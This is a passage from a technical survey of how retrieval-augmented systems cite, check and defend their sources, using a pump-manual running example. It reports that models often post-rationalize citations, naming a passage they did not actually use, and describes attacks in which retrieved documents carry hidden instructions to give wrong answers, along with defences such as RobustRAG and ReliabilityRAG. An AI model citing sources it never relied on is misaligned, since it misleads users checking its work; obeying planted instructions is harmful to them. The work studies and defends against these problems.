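The more freely an answer rewords its sources, the harder it is to check against them. In *The Extractive-Abstractive Spectrum*, Worledge, Hashimoto and Guestrin (2024) compared seven systems whose output ranged from lists of search extracts to freely rewritten answers. Human raters found the more heavily rewritten answers up to 200% more useful, but the share of properly cited sentences fell by up to 50%, and checking the citations took up to three times as long.

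### Citations added after the answer

A citation can fully support a claim even if the model never used the cited passage. In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) call this post-rationalization, where the model answers from parametric knowledge and then looks for a passage that fits. They define a citation as faithful only if the document was in the retrieved context, supports the statement and helped to cause it.

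Suppose a model is asked for the capital of Germany and receives one passage that names Berlin as the capital and another about Berlin's nightlife. If the model answers from memory, citing the nightlife passage is visibly wrong, but citing the other passage looks the same as if the model had taken its answer from there.

Some systems are designed to write the answer first and search for supporting sources afterwards. Others generate citations along with the answer, but this does not guarantee that the model used the passages it cites. Written reasoning does not settle the matter either, since Yang and colleagues found that final answers often omit doubts expressed in the reasoning.

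The difference matters when a document changes. If the model gives a limit of 85 °C from memory and cites revision C, which gives the same limit, the citation is correct. If revision D then lowers the limit to 80 °C, the model may still answer 85 °C. An engineer who had checked the earlier citation would have had no warning.

Wallat and colleagues tested Command R+, a model built for RAG, by copying a few words from its answer into a different document and asking the question again. When the words went into a relevant document that the model had not cited, it cited that document for the same statement 57% of the time, compared with 12% when they went into a random document. They interpret this as a sign that the model was matching words instead of citing the source of its answer.

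Their test lacked a control without the planted words. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, added one and ran the test on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. In one example, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger played the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about him. The researchers then added four words from its answer, "Heath Ledger plays the", to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon, although the Ledger article was still in its input.

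When the planted words were added to a relevant but uncited passage, the citation moved there for 14.0%, 9.1% and 14.8% of claims on three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, and for 2.9% on a fourth set based on other web text. These rates are far below the 57% for Command R+, but the studies used different models and counted differently. Wallat and colleagues included only answers in which the planted words appeared again.

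The control also showed that one result was misleading. When Khan and Bhuyan planted the words in a passage that the model had already cited for another sentence, between 79% and 90% of the new answers cited that passage somewhere. Without the planted words the figure was 100%, because the researchers had chosen passages that the model already cited. When they counted only citations attached to the claim in question, 11% to 20% had moved.

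Even the controlled result has an innocent explanation. After the change, the cartoon summary contains the words "Heath Ledger plays the", so a model told to answer from the passages might be citing text that matches. Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge this and did not check the cases by hand. The test shows that a few copied words can redirect a citation, but not where the original answer came from.

They also tested three search agents developers had built from the same model by rewarding correct final answers. The agents' citations were about as easy to redirect as the original model's, and one agent did slightly worse on the web questions. The study could probably have detected an improvement of about seven percentage points, so a smaller one remains possible.

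### Removing sources to test reliance

Removing a source and seeing whether the answer changes is a more direct test of reliance. Rorseth, Godfrey and colleagues (2025) do this systematically in *Rule-Based Explanations for Retrieval-Augmented LLM Systems* and express the results as two kinds of rule. A retention rule states that the answer has some property whenever certain sources are present, regardless of which others are there. An omission rule states that the answer has some property whenever certain sources are absent.

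For example, suppose the operator's question retrieves documents A, B and C. Document C is the installation chapter, which contains no temperature limit. The table compares three cases, assuming that the model has no other knowledge of the pump and abstains when the documents do not contain the answer.

| Documents in the input | Only A gives the limit | A and B both give the limit | A and B are both needed |
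|---|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | 85 °C | 85 °C | 85 °C |
| B and C (A removed) | Abstains | 85 °C | Abstains |
| A and C (B removed) | 85 °C | 85 °C | Abstains |
| A and B (C removed) | 85 °C | 85 °C | 85 °C |
| C (A and B removed) | Abstains | Abstains | Abstains |

If only document A gives the limit, removing A shows that the answer depends on it. If A is the manual and B is a wall chart with the same limit, removing either one changes nothing, because the other still supplies the answer. Someone who removed only one document at a time would conclude that the answer depends on neither. Removing both shows that it depends on them.

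In the last column, the limit follows only from the two documents together. For example, A might contain an instruction to shut down at the grease's rated temperature, and B might list that temperature as 85 °C. Removing either document changes the answer. Rorseth and colleagues describe a similar case with five medical documents, in which a system wrongly plays down rehabilitation for Long COVID. The error always occurs when two faulty documents are both present, but not always when only one of them is.

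Testing every combination of n documents takes 2ⁿ tests, which is eight for three documents and 1,024 for ten. Rorseth and colleagues reduce the work by skipping combinations that earlier results have already ruled out. With ten documents, their method still needed about 500 model calls to find all the retention rules and 250 to find all the omission rules. They regard ten as a practical limit unless documents are tested in groups. An engineer could make that many calls to investigate one bad answer, but it would hardly be practical to make them for every question an operator asks.

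What a model learned in training can also make this test misleading. Rorseth and colleagues asked GPT-5 Mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 questions that need two Wikipedia passages, and told them to answer "N/A" if the sources were insufficient. All three often gave the right answer with a necessary passage missing, sometimes by guessing and sometimes because another passage contained the same information. So if an answer stays the same after a document is removed, that doesn't prove the model ignored the document when it was there. The model may have used the document at first and relied on memory after it was removed.

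Duplicate evidence is common enough to affect such tests. In *One Fact, Many Places*, Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026) examined questions about long documents with charts and tables. For 19.5% of the questions in their main sample, a fact needed for the answer also appeared somewhere that the benchmark did not list as evidence. A check by human reviewers suggested the true figure was closer to a third. In financial reports it was 54%, based on only 26 questions. A collection of manuals, checklists and wall charts probably contains at least as many duplicates.

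The researchers measured the effect by covering parts of the pages with grey boxes and asking the questions again. GPT-6.1 Sol had correctly answered 32 questions about facts that appeared more than once. It still answered 30 correctly when only the listed evidence was covered, but only 17 when every known copy was covered. Covering only the listed evidence would therefore have hidden the model's dependence on the fact for 13 of the 32 answers (41%). For the other three models, the share was between 46% and 56%. These samples are small and specially selected, and some answers stayed correct because the value was still visible elsewhere on the page.

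Removing every copy of a fact shows whether the answer depends on it, but not which copy the model used. Yuan and colleagues point out that no combination of removals can show this when two passages give the same information. An answer that cites the manual may have come from the wall chart. This is harmless while the two agree, but the plant may later update the manual and forget to update the chart.

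### A perfect citation of the wrong document

An explanation can pass checks for coverage, quotation, support and reliance even when the advice is dangerous. If the search returns only the superseded revision B, the system can quote its limit of 95 °C exactly, and removing revision B will change the answer, as the reliance check requires.

Zhang and colleagues likewise caution that, under their own measure, a fully supported claim may be wrong because its source is out of date, and a poorly supported one may be correct. Their collection includes a 2019 guideline on preventing heart disease alongside 2025 and 2026 guidelines on blood pressure and cholesterol. A quote from the 2019 guideline would pass every stage of their test even if a newer guideline had changed the advice.

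*When fluency outpaces provenance*, an article on health misinformation, therefore adds the question of whether the source is adequate for the user's situation and intended action. This depends on factors such as the source's date, the population it covers and the authority of the institution behind it. A quote seldom contains this information, and source removal does not supply it, although removal can help trace an error once someone has recognised the answer as wrong.

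Citations also cannot reveal a document that the answer leaves out. If the system recommends 85 °C and quotes revision C accurately, the operator cannot learn from the explanation that the vendor bulletin sets a limit of 80 °C.

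## Which automatic checks catch the errors?

Few readers have time to compare every answer with its sources, so many systems add automatic checks. Each check compares two things and can only catch errors that make them differ. Suppose the pump system answers 95 °C because it retrieved revision B, which has since been replaced. Comparing the answer with the retrieved page won't reveal the error, because the two match, but checking revision B against a list of replaced manuals will.

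| Check | What it compares | Errors it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Groundedness test | Each claim in the answer with the retrieved passages | Passages that are outdated, false or one-sided |
| Contradiction detection | The passages with one another | Errors that all the passages share, and facts that only one passage covers |
| Repeated answers | The answer with other answers to the same question | Errors that the model makes every time |
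| Register lookup | The cited document with a list of replaced documents | Replacements missing from the list, and misreadings of a valid document |
| LLM judge | Whatever its prompt contains | Errors in the material it relies on |

### Claims against passages

A groundedness test splits an answer into single claims and checks whether the retrieved context supports each one:

groundedness = supported claims / all claims

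Suppose the system advises the operator to shut down at 85 °C, wait 30 minutes, check the oil and restart at half speed. If the passages support everything except the 30 minutes, the score is 3/4. An invented temperature limit would give the same score, although it is far more dangerous. An answer copied from revision B scores 1.

The best detectors still make many mistakes. LLM-AggreFact, a public benchmark described in *A Leaderboard for Grounded Factuality*, tests whether models can tell if a document supports a claim. Its metric, balanced accuracy, is the average of the share of supported claims that a detector accepts and the share of unsupported claims that it catches. Guessing gives 50%. *HalluGuard* (2025) lists a score of 77.6% for the open model Qwen3-32B. In *GauntletScore*, Hobbs and Hinson (2026) report 79.5% for a commercial checker that combines three models, which matches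 the best published system as of mid-November 2026. Hobbs and Hinson founded the company that sells the checker, but they fixed its settings before the test and released its predictions.

The average covers 11 collections, on which GauntletScore's results range from 60% to 91%. Checkers with similar averages can make different errors. GauntletScore accepted 81.9% of the supported claims and caught 77.2% of the unsupported ones, while one of its three component models, used alone, accepted 89.1% and caught only 66.6%.

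A single wrong detail in an otherwise correct text is especially easy to miss. In one collection of news summaries, that component model caught 21 of 57 unsupported summaries. GauntletScore caught 33, partly because it checked each sentence separately. Advice with one wrong number among several correct steps poses a similar problem.

LLM judges also tend to miss unsupported additions that are true. *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs* (2025) attributes this to knowledge the judge learned in training, since judges caught 88.1% of such additions when they were changed to be false. A judge that had learned 90 °C as the usual limit for pumps might therefore accept 90 °C in an answer even if the manual gives 85 °C.

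Tests with planted errors can make detectors look much better than they are. In *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026) compared detectors using F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines the share of errors caught with the share of flags that are right. A detector they had trained for the task scored 0.996 on errors a model had written on request. On errors models had made without being asked to, it scored 0.67 on one benchmark and 0.66 on another.

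An untrained judge, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, did slightly better on the second of these benchmarks. It caught 82% of the faulty answers, and 60% of its flags were right. But its F1 fell from 0.71 on sources under 1,000 characters to 0.62 on sources over 5,000 characters (only about two pages). Individual human annotators were right only about 77% of the time. The detectors in this comparison are older than the strongest models of 2026.

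### Passages against one another

Contradiction detection can warn of a source conflict that a groundedness test misses. One method reduces each document to facts made up of a thing, a property and a value. Revision C gives (bearing, maximum temperature, 85 °C) and the vendor bulletin gives (bearing, maximum temperature, 80 °C). The thing and the property match but the values differ, so the software flags both documents.

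*A Hierarchical Consistency Framework for Auditing Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (González and Díaz, 2026) uses this method in a three-level audit. The first level measures contradictions and poor structure in the whole collection. The second measures how closely the retrieved passages match the question. In the third, an LLM judge scores whether the passages support the answer without contradicting it.

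Their test was small. They started with five clean documents, on physics, medicine, history, geography and biology, and built three more collections from them:

- the clean documents plus five copies with altered facts;
- the five documents with damage such as cut-off or repeated text;
- all of these plus five documents with both altered facts and damage.

Mistral Small 4 answered the same 25 questions using each of the four collections, and one person compared the 100 answers with reference answers. The same model also checked the documents and answers.

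The audit found conflicting values for 58 of 882 entity-property pairs in the collection with altered facts and none in the clean collection. The altered collection also had the highest average similarity between questions and passages but the lowest average score for answer consistency. The retriever's similarity scores therefore did not reveal the contradictions.

The most useful cases were correct answers with contradictory evidence. The system gave the right date for the execution of Louis XVI, 21 January 1793, although another retrieved passage gave 28 January. This answer would pass a check against an answer key, but the audit scored it 0.41 out of 1 and identified the conflicting statement. Given the same two passages again, the model might give the wrong date.

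González and Díaz did not measure how often the audit raises false alarms or misses contradictions. Its first step, extracting the facts, recovered 34 of the 40 facts they looked for. The software then compares names, ignoring only differences in capitalization and accents, so it would treat "Spain" and "Kingdom of Spain" as different countries and could overlook a conflict between a "bearing limit" and a "maximum bearing temperature". It can also report a false conflict if it drops the dates from two limits that applied in different years.

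### Answers against other answers

Another check is to ask the model the same question several times. If page 41 is missing and the model guesses the limit for hot liquid, it may answer 70 °C, then 80 °C, then 75 °C, and the disagreement is a sign of guessing.

Comparing repeated answers fails to catch an error if the model makes the same mistake every time. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) calls this a self-consistent error, and counts a wrong answer as one if 15 further answers all mean the same thing as the first. *Rethinking Hallucinations* (2026) points out that measuring a model's uncertainty cannot deal with such errors, which may require checking the answer against outside sources.

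Retrieval makes these errors more likely, because the same passage is in the input each time. A model that follows revision B will answer 95 °C however many times the software repeats the query.

The results also vary widely between benchmarks. Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues tested SelfCheckGPT, a well-known version of this check, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On their own benchmark, it caught 73% of the faulty answers, and 63% of the answers it flagged were faulty. On the question-answering part of another benchmark, RAGTruth, it caught 92% of the faulty answers, but only 21% of the answers it flagged were faulty. The reported scores imply that about 18% of all answers in that part were faulty, so the check was hardly better than flagging answers at random.

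### A register with half its links removed

The simplest check is to look up a cited document in a register of replaced documents, which needs no language model. Registers are seldom complete, so a system could give the register's entry to an LLM judge along with the documents, and the judge might detect what the register leaves out.

Shah and colleagues tested this arrangement on their 48 replaced internet standards. For each one, they wrote an answer that wrongly cited the old standard. They matched it with three correct answers as controls:

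- one that cited the new standard;
- one that cited the old standard for a date before its replacement;
- one that cited a different old standard, which a later one had updated without replacing.

The controls matter because a judge could catch every wrong citation by flagging every old standard. In a pilot, Qwen 2.5 32B caught 42 of the 48 wrong citations, but it also flagged 43 of the 48 controls, which cited an old standard while it was still valid.

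Each judge received the question, the answer, and the titles, dates and abstracts of the older and newer standards. The researchers had deleted any sentence in the abstracts stating that the newer standard replaced the older one. A judge got credit for catching an error only if it gave as its reason that a newer standard had replaced the cited one.

When given an entry from the complete register, each of the four judges caught 47 or 48 of the 48 wrong citations, as would a plain lookup. The researchers then removed half the links, so the register's entries for 24 standards now read "in force" and a lookup would catch none of those errors. The table shows how many of these 24 each judge caught, and how often each wrongly flagged the 48 standards that a later standard had only updated.

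| Judge | Caught, texts only | Caught, incomplete register | Caught, register with warning | False alarms, texts only | False alarms, incomplete register | False alarms, register with warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 | 22 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 | 23 | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 | 17 | 9 | 4 | 7 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 | 5 | 6 | 0 | 1 |

All four judges did worse with the incomplete register than with no register, and they passed nearly all the missed citations without comment. The same happened with a second random set of removed links, although half of its 24 standards were also in the first set. Replacing "in force" with the accurate label "no replacement recorded" helped little. Claude then caught 11 citations, GPT-5.5 caught 10, Gemini caught 6 and Gemma caught none.

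The judges failed to report conflicts partly because of the reply format. When the researchers gave them the option to report that the register conflicted with the texts, Gemini used it for 14 of the 24 standards. The other three judges rarely or never did.

After the judges were warned that the register was incomplete and might omit replacements, Gemini, GPT-5.5 and Claude mostly went back to judging from the texts, where the main clue is resemblance. A new standard often repeats the title and much of the abstract of the one it replaces. An update can also closely resemble its predecessor. When judges worked from the texts alone, every update they wrongly flagged had a title nearly identical to its predecessor's. Relying on resemblance again therefore brought back both the correct flags and the false alarms.

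Shah and colleagues argue that a judge weighing the register against the texts would have had no reason to flag more updates, because the register's entries for those standards were correct. That seems a little strict, since the judge could not identify which "in force" entries were correct, and a warning about the whole register was some reason to doubt all of them.

The study has only 24 affected standards per draw, and Claude's improvement with the warning was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Internet standards may also be an easy case. When the old and new titles differed, GPT-5.5 caught 13 of 15 wrong citations from the texts alone, while Claude caught 7 and Gemma caught 2. Contract amendments often look nothing like the contract they change, so judges might miss more of them.

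### How many flags are real?

A check with good error rates can still produce mostly false alarms if wrong answers are rare. Suppose a system gives 1,000 answers, of which 50 are wrong. A check that catches 80% of the wrong answers and falsely flags 10% of the correct ones will catch 40 errors and miss 10. It will also flag 95 correct answers, so only about 30% of the 135 flagged answers are wrong.

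The same check looks much better if the system is worse:

| Out of 1,000 answers | 50 wrong | 200 wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers flagged | 40 | 160 |
| Correct answers flagged | 95 | 80 |
| Share of flags that are real | 30% | 67% |
| Wrong answers missed | 10 | 40 |

In general, if a share p of the answers is wrong, and the check catches a share s of those and falsely flags a share f of the rest, then

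share of flags that are real = p·s / (p·s + (1 − p)·f)

The check is still useful when 50 answers are wrong, because only 10 of the 865 unflagged answers contain an error. But a reviewer who finds that seven flags in ten are false may stop reading them.

The largest collection in Hobbs and Hinson's test, RAGTruth, has 15,102 supported claims and 1,269 unsupported ones. GauntletScore caught 90.8% of the unsupported claims, about 1,150, but also rejected 15.1% of the supported ones, about 2,280, so only about a third of its flags were correct. The component model that accepted more claims would have raised about 2,100 flags, nearly half of them correct, but it would have missed about 270 unsupported claims instead of about 120. GauntletScore has the higher balanced accuracy, but that measure does not account for how rare the errors are.

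The share of wrong answers varies between models, and newer models do not always make fewer errors. Hobbs and Hinson cite an October 2026 leaderboard of document summaries, on which the latest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI had hallucination rates ranging from 6.5% to 19.2%. GPT-4.1, from April 2025, had a rate of 5.6%.

A catch rate of 80% also applies only to the kind of error the check can detect. Even a perfect groundedness check would have passed most of one system's wrong answers in Butler and Butler's legal test.

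### Two checks that share a source

Adding a second check could catch most of the remaining 10 errors. If each check catches 80% of the 50 wrong answers, and their misses are unrelated, both miss 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%, or two answers. However, flagging every answer that fails either check would also raise the number of false alarms from 95 to about 180.

Suppose that both checks compare the answer with the retrieved text, and that eight of the 10 errors each check misses come from outdated pages. Neither check can detect those eight, so together they miss at least eight errors instead of two. Using both may still increase false alarms. Multiplying the miss rates is valid only if the checks fail for unrelated reasons.

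*TriShieldRAG* (2026) tested three models from three companies on the same retrieved context, all of it deliberately misleading. Their agreement score was 0.96, but they were wrong 99% of the time, so their agreement showed only that the context was self-consistent.

Different models can share errors even when no document is misleading. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. This is close to what a groundedness test does. The average correlation between their errors was 0.391. The formula for overlapping sources that Shao and colleagues used gives the number of independent votes that the panel is worth:

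9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2

The majority answer of nine models was right on 72.0% of 1,000 items, and the best single model was right on 71.8%. In a simulation with independent errors, the majority was right on about 94%. All nine models were wrong on 51 items, when fewer than one would be expected by chance. When all nine agreed, they were right only 90.9% of the time. People also disagree on many of the items, which lowers all these scores, but Kohli estimates that differences in difficulty explain only 6.8% of the gap between 72% and 94%.

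In the register experiment, the lookup and the judge would have caught more wrong citations if they had used separate sources. When the judge received the entry from the incomplete register, which the lookup also uses, Gemini caught 25 of the 48 wrong citations and GPT-5.5 caught 33. If the software had done the lookup itself and given the judge only the texts, the lookup would have caught the 24 listed replacements and either model would have caught 23 of the other 24, for a total of 47. This arrangement would also have produced the false alarms that each judge raised from the texts alone.

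### Setting an error limit in advance

Conformal methods use past cases to choose a threshold that keeps the error rate below a set limit. Suppose a plant wants at most 10% of its system's answers to contain a false claim. The software scores each claim by how well the documents support it and deletes claims that score below the threshold.

1. Engineers take 99 past questions and mark every claim in the system's answers as true or false.
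2. For each question, the software finds the lowest threshold that would have removed all the false claims.
3. It sorts these 99 thresholds and uses the 90th smallest for future answers.

The reason this works is simple. A new question also has a lowest threshold that would remove all its false claims. If the new question resembles the old ones, that threshold is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking of all 100. It therefore has a 90% chance of being no higher than the one the plant chose, in which case the software removes every false claim. For n past questions and an error limit α, the rule is to take the threshold at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. The guarantee is

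P(every remaining claim is true) ≥ 1 − α

The guarantee holds even if the scores are poor, but the threshold then has to be high and removes many true claims as well. An answer with no claims left counts as a success, since it contains nothing false.

The method assumes exchangeability, meaning that the new case could have been any one of the calibration cases. A change to the document collection can break this assumption. Suppose revision D lowers the limit to 80 °C, but revision C stays in the collection. The claim that the limit is 85 °C is now false, yet it still gets a high score because revision C supports it. No such error occurred among the 99 past questions, so the threshold does not account for it. More than 10% of answers may then contain a false claim, and nothing in the software shows that the 10% limit no longer holds.

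Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, tested what happens when the assumption fails. They set thresholds using claims written by GPT-4, then applied those thresholds to answers from Qwen3-4B. The share of answers without false claims could fall below the target, especially on mathematics problems. It also dropped sharply when they replaced some true claims with plausible false ones. Including enough similar false claims in the calibration cases brought the share back to the target, but filtering then removed every claim from many more answers.

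A conformal method can also limit how often a search result leaves out the evidence a reviewer needs. In *Two-Sided Conformal Evidence Sets for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Jenkins and Cardei (2026) select one set of passages that support a claim and another set that contradict it. In one example, the claim is that there were fewer than 40,626 confirmed coronavirus cases on a certain date. One version of a Wikipedia paragraph gives 40,625 and another gives 40,627, and the reviewer sees both.

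Jenkins and Cardei aimed for each set to include at least one correct passage 90% of the time, provided that the candidates contained one. On a benchmark built from such revisions, the supporting set did so for 92.1% of claims and the contradicting set for 92.9%. On FEVER, another fact-checking benchmark, the figures were 83.3% and 81.5%, even though the thresholds came from other FEVER claims. They suspect that the claims differed too much between groups of Wikipedia pages. When they applied the FEVER threshold for supporting passages to the first benchmark, the supporting set's figure fell to 77.9%.

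The guarantee does not apply when the search fails. In a small trial with a live search, the system retrieved no supporting passage for 176 of 194 claims. Most of these claims were the model's own remarks about missing context, so the trial was an extreme case. But 142 claims had no relevant evidence at all, and the system did not abstain on any of them.

Changing the retriever can also invalidate the limit. Geissler, Carella and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Dependable Retrieval-Augmented Generation Using Factual Confidence Prediction*, use a conformal method to select passages from the correct source. They caution that its guarantees do not always hold, because exchangeability depends on how the retriever works.

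After such a change, the plant has to calibrate again. Computing a new threshold takes almost no time, but engineers first have to label a new set of answers. Even a valid limit applies only to the average over all questions. If most questions concern one common pump, the error rate for a rarely used pump could be far above 10% while the overall rate stays below it.

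## How can a system be built and tested so that bad documents do less harm?

Automatic checks act on an answer the model has already written, but engineers can also act earlier, starting when a document enters the collection. These measures require staff time or extra model calls, and each relies on an assumption that may fail in a real collection.

### Sorting out versions before anyone searches

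If the pump collection recorded that revision C replaced revision B, the search could leave revision B out. Often nobody has recorded this, so software has to work out which files are versions of the same document. *GVD* (Sediqin, Thoppanahalli and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does this and sends important changes to a person.

GVD treats each document as a list of rules, which people approve before the software uses them. When a new document arrives, the software compares it with a stored document and calculates the share of each document's rules that have a close match in the other. It puts the two in the same version family only if both shares are at least 75%. For example, if 38 of revision C's 44 rules (86%) have a close match in revision B, and 37 of revision B's 40 rules (93%) have one in revision C, the two revisions join the same family.

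The software then compares the incoming rules with those already in the family. It drops duplicates, adds rules that are new, and holds contradictions and partial changes for review. A reviewer would see a change from 85 °C to 80 °C but not a sentence that only rewords an existing rule.

Sediqin and colleagues tested GVD on 120 company guideline documents. On 300 pairs of documents, half of them from the same family, it reached an F1 of 0.97. The detailed scores imply that it missed about four links and made about five wrong ones. RETSim, an existing detector of near-duplicate text, missed about as many but made about 13 wrong ones.

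Only 381 of 4,396 decisions about single rules (8.7%) went to a person for review. The software dropped another 2,719 rules as duplicates, and a mistake there would be hard to notice. One of the paper's examples of harmless rewording changes "commercial is announced and heard" to "commercial is announced and follows", which looks like a change of meaning. Reviewers checked a sample of the automatic decisions and found that none had let through an important change.

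The two-way comparison works poorly for short amendments. Suppose the 2025 amendment to the pump manual contains only one rule, on the grade of oil. That rule matches one in revision C, so the first share is 100%. But only one of revision C's 44 rules has a match in the amendment, so the second share is 2%. The software would put the amendment in its own family, and because it compares rules only within a family, no reviewer would learn that the amendment changes revision C. The vendor bulletin would probably go unchecked for the same reason. Someone would have to link such documents by hand.

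### Leaving archived versions out of the search

Sediqin and colleagues did not measure whether GVD improves answers. Sulpovar, Konsynski and colleagues (2026), in *ContextNest*, did measure answers in a small test of keeping archived versions away from the model. They wrote an archived version of six invented company documents, each contradicting the current version on five facts, and asked one question about each fact. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered the 30 questions with three kinds of search:

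- A keyword search of current and archived versions led to 28 correct answers.
- The same keyword search of current versions only led to 27.
- ContextNest, which selects current documents by tags such as "runbook" and "incident", led to 29.

Any team can leave archived files out of an ordinary index, so the fair comparison for ContextNest is the keyword search of current versions. That search did worst, even though it could not return an outdated document. But only one question separated each method from the next, so the results do not establish a ranking of the three. In an earlier run of ten questions without archived versions, the keyword search answered nine correctly and ContextNest eight.

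Two of the failures are more informative than the totals. When asked which error format the company's programming interfaces use, the model confidently gave the archived format, because the search of mixed versions had returned the archived document. A clean index prevents that error. When asked what defines the most severe class of incident, the model replied that its context lacked the answer, because both keyword searches had missed the right document. ContextNest found the document through its tags, but people have to assign tags and keep them accurate. ContextNest also used about a third as many input tokens as the keyword searches. Sulpovar has a financial interest in the company that develops ContextNest.

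Experiments by Ahmed and colleagues provide better evidence for a clean index. Models given only the current medical document almost always answered correctly. Old versions can go into a separate archive that the system searches only when a question concerns the past.

### Passages that can correct a biased question

The wording of a question can also cause a search to return bad documents. *Beyond Semantic Relevance* (Liu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who wrongly believes that shark cartilage cures cancer and asks, "How does shark cartilage stop tumors?" A search by similarity will probably return pages that repeat this claim, since their wording is closest to the question. Similarly, if an operator asks whether 95 °C is still fine, the search is more likely to return an old checklist with that number.

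Their system, CoRM-RAG, re-sorts search results by how well each passage leads a model to the right answer despite a biased question. To train it, the researchers took questions with known answers and had a language model rewrite each one in five ways. Some versions contained a false assumption, as in "Steve Jobs still runs Apple today, who's the CEO?", and others added an irrelevant remark. Another model then answered every version using one passage at a time. The passage's score is

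score = correctly answered versions / all versions

so a passage that leads to the right answer for four of the five versions scores 0.8. Doing this for every live question would be far too slow, so Liu and colleagues trained a small model to predict the score directly from the question and the passage.

On 3,610 biased questions, Qwen3-8B's accuracy was 40.9% with an ordinary re-ranker and 52.6% with CoRM-RAG. Both took about 0.2 seconds per question. A more conventional re-ranker trained on the same biased questions reached 48.0%, so the training data accounts for about seven of the 11.7 points and the new method for the rest. Re-ranking the passages with GPT-4o gave 51.0% but took about 20 seconds per question.

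Nearly half of the answers were still wrong, and training required about 10,000 questions with known answers, more than most plants have. CoRM-RAG also has no information about which revision is in force. Revision B's limit is worded as firmly as revision C's, so the system would still need a clean index or a re-ranker that accounts for recency.

### Answering from each passage separately

When all the passages are in one prompt, a single bad one can change how the model uses the others. RobustRAG, the method in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024), avoids this by having the model answer from each passage separately and then combining the answers. It is a defence against deliberately planted false passages, but it also applies to honest errors because it makes no assumption about what the bad passage contains.

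The guarantee is easiest to see with a vote. Suppose the search returns ten passages, one of them bad. Of the nine good ones, five lead to the answer 85 °C, two lead to 80 °C and two to no answer. The bad passage can add only one vote, so the closest possible result is five to three. In general, the bad passages cannot change the winner if

lead among the good passages > number of bad passages

Voting works well for multiple-choice questions, but free-form answers vary in wording. RobustRAG therefore counts how many of the separate answers contain each keyword and has the model write a final answer from the most frequent keywords.

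Xiang and colleagues tested this with Mistral-7B on 100 questions about recent news. Without bad passages, the method was 71% accurate, compared with 69% for ordinary RAG. For 38% of the questions, they could prove that the answer would be correct whatever a single bad passage contained. Under an actual attack with hidden instructions, the method was 72% accurate, while ordinary RAG fell to 5%. The guarantee weakened as the number of bad passages grew, and it disappeared when five of the ten passages were bad. Answering took 1.16 to 3.65 times as long as with ordinary RAG.

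The method can lose answers that need several passages. If the manual's instruction is to shut down at the grease's rated temperature and only a data sheet gives that temperature, a model that reads either passage alone cannot give the limit. Putting several passages in each group helps only a little. If the software places k passages at random in equal groups of g, the chance that two particular passages end up together is

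(g − 1) / (k − 1)

If ten passages are grouped in pairs, the chance that the manual and the data sheet end up together is 1/9, or 11%. With two groups of five, the chance rises to 4/9, or 44%, but one bad passage can then corrupt one of the two votes. Even if the manual and the data sheet are in the same group, the other groups may outvote it. Xiang and colleagues suggest splitting a question that needs both documents into parts that single passages can answer, for example by first asking for the grease's rated temperature. They tested only questions that one passage can answer.

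### Removing the minority

*ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) also has the model answer from each document separately, but uses those answers only to choose documents. A smaller model compares every pair of answers, 45 pairs for ten documents, and marks those that contradict each other. The software then finds the largest set of documents whose answers do not conflict, breaking ties in favour of documents that the search ranked higher. Finally, the main model reads that set together and writes the answer.

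The table shows GPT-4o-mini's accuracy with ten documents on two sets of questions, RealtimeQA and Natural Questions (NQ). In the attacks, either the first or the last document contained hidden instructions to give a wrong answer.

| Method | RealtimeQA, no attack | RealtimeQA, bad one first | RealtimeQA, bad one last | NQ, no attack | NQ, bad one first | NQ, bad one last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
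| All documents in one prompt | 77% | 49% | 64% | 66.6% | 31.2% | 41.0% |
| RobustRAG with keywords | 71% | 68% | 70% | 60.4% | 57.6% | 59.4% |
| ReliabilityRAG | 76% | 70% | 76% | 66.0% | 59.6% | 65.4% |

ReliabilityRAG kept nearly all the accuracy of ordinary RAG when there was no attack, and lost at most about six points when there was one. It would choose exactly the good documents if its contradiction detector made no mistakes, fewer than half of the documents were bad, and the good ones all agreed. With an imperfect detector, the guarantee holds only if at most a fifth of the documents are bad, and the chance of excluding all the bad ones approaches 100% only as the number of documents grows.

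Reading the chosen documents together does not fully solve the problem when an answer needs several documents. Shen and colleagues removed every document from which the model had answered "I don't know" before they looked for contradictions. That step would probably remove both the grease instruction and the data sheet.

Newer methods call the main model less often. *RAGSentinel* (Quan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) passes each document through a small model and removes those that change the small model's internal activity in an unusual way, so the main model runs only once. Its proof assumes that bad documents make up less than half of the results and that the small model's activity clearly separates them from the good ones. A false claim about who recorded a song may well stand out this way, but revision B may not, because it differs from revision C in only a few numbers.

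*PRA-RAG* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) compares small combinations of passages and looks for a region of similar meaning that contains more than half of them. This can work only if most combinations contain no bad passage. Ten passages form 45 pairs. If two passages are bad, 28 pairs are clean, but if three are bad, only 21 are, which is less than half. The paper reports 71% accuracy on one benchmark when a fifth of the passages were bad, and the attack succeeded on 1% of questions. It proves a limit on how far bad passages can shift the numerical representation of the retrieved text, but this does not guarantee that the answer is correct.

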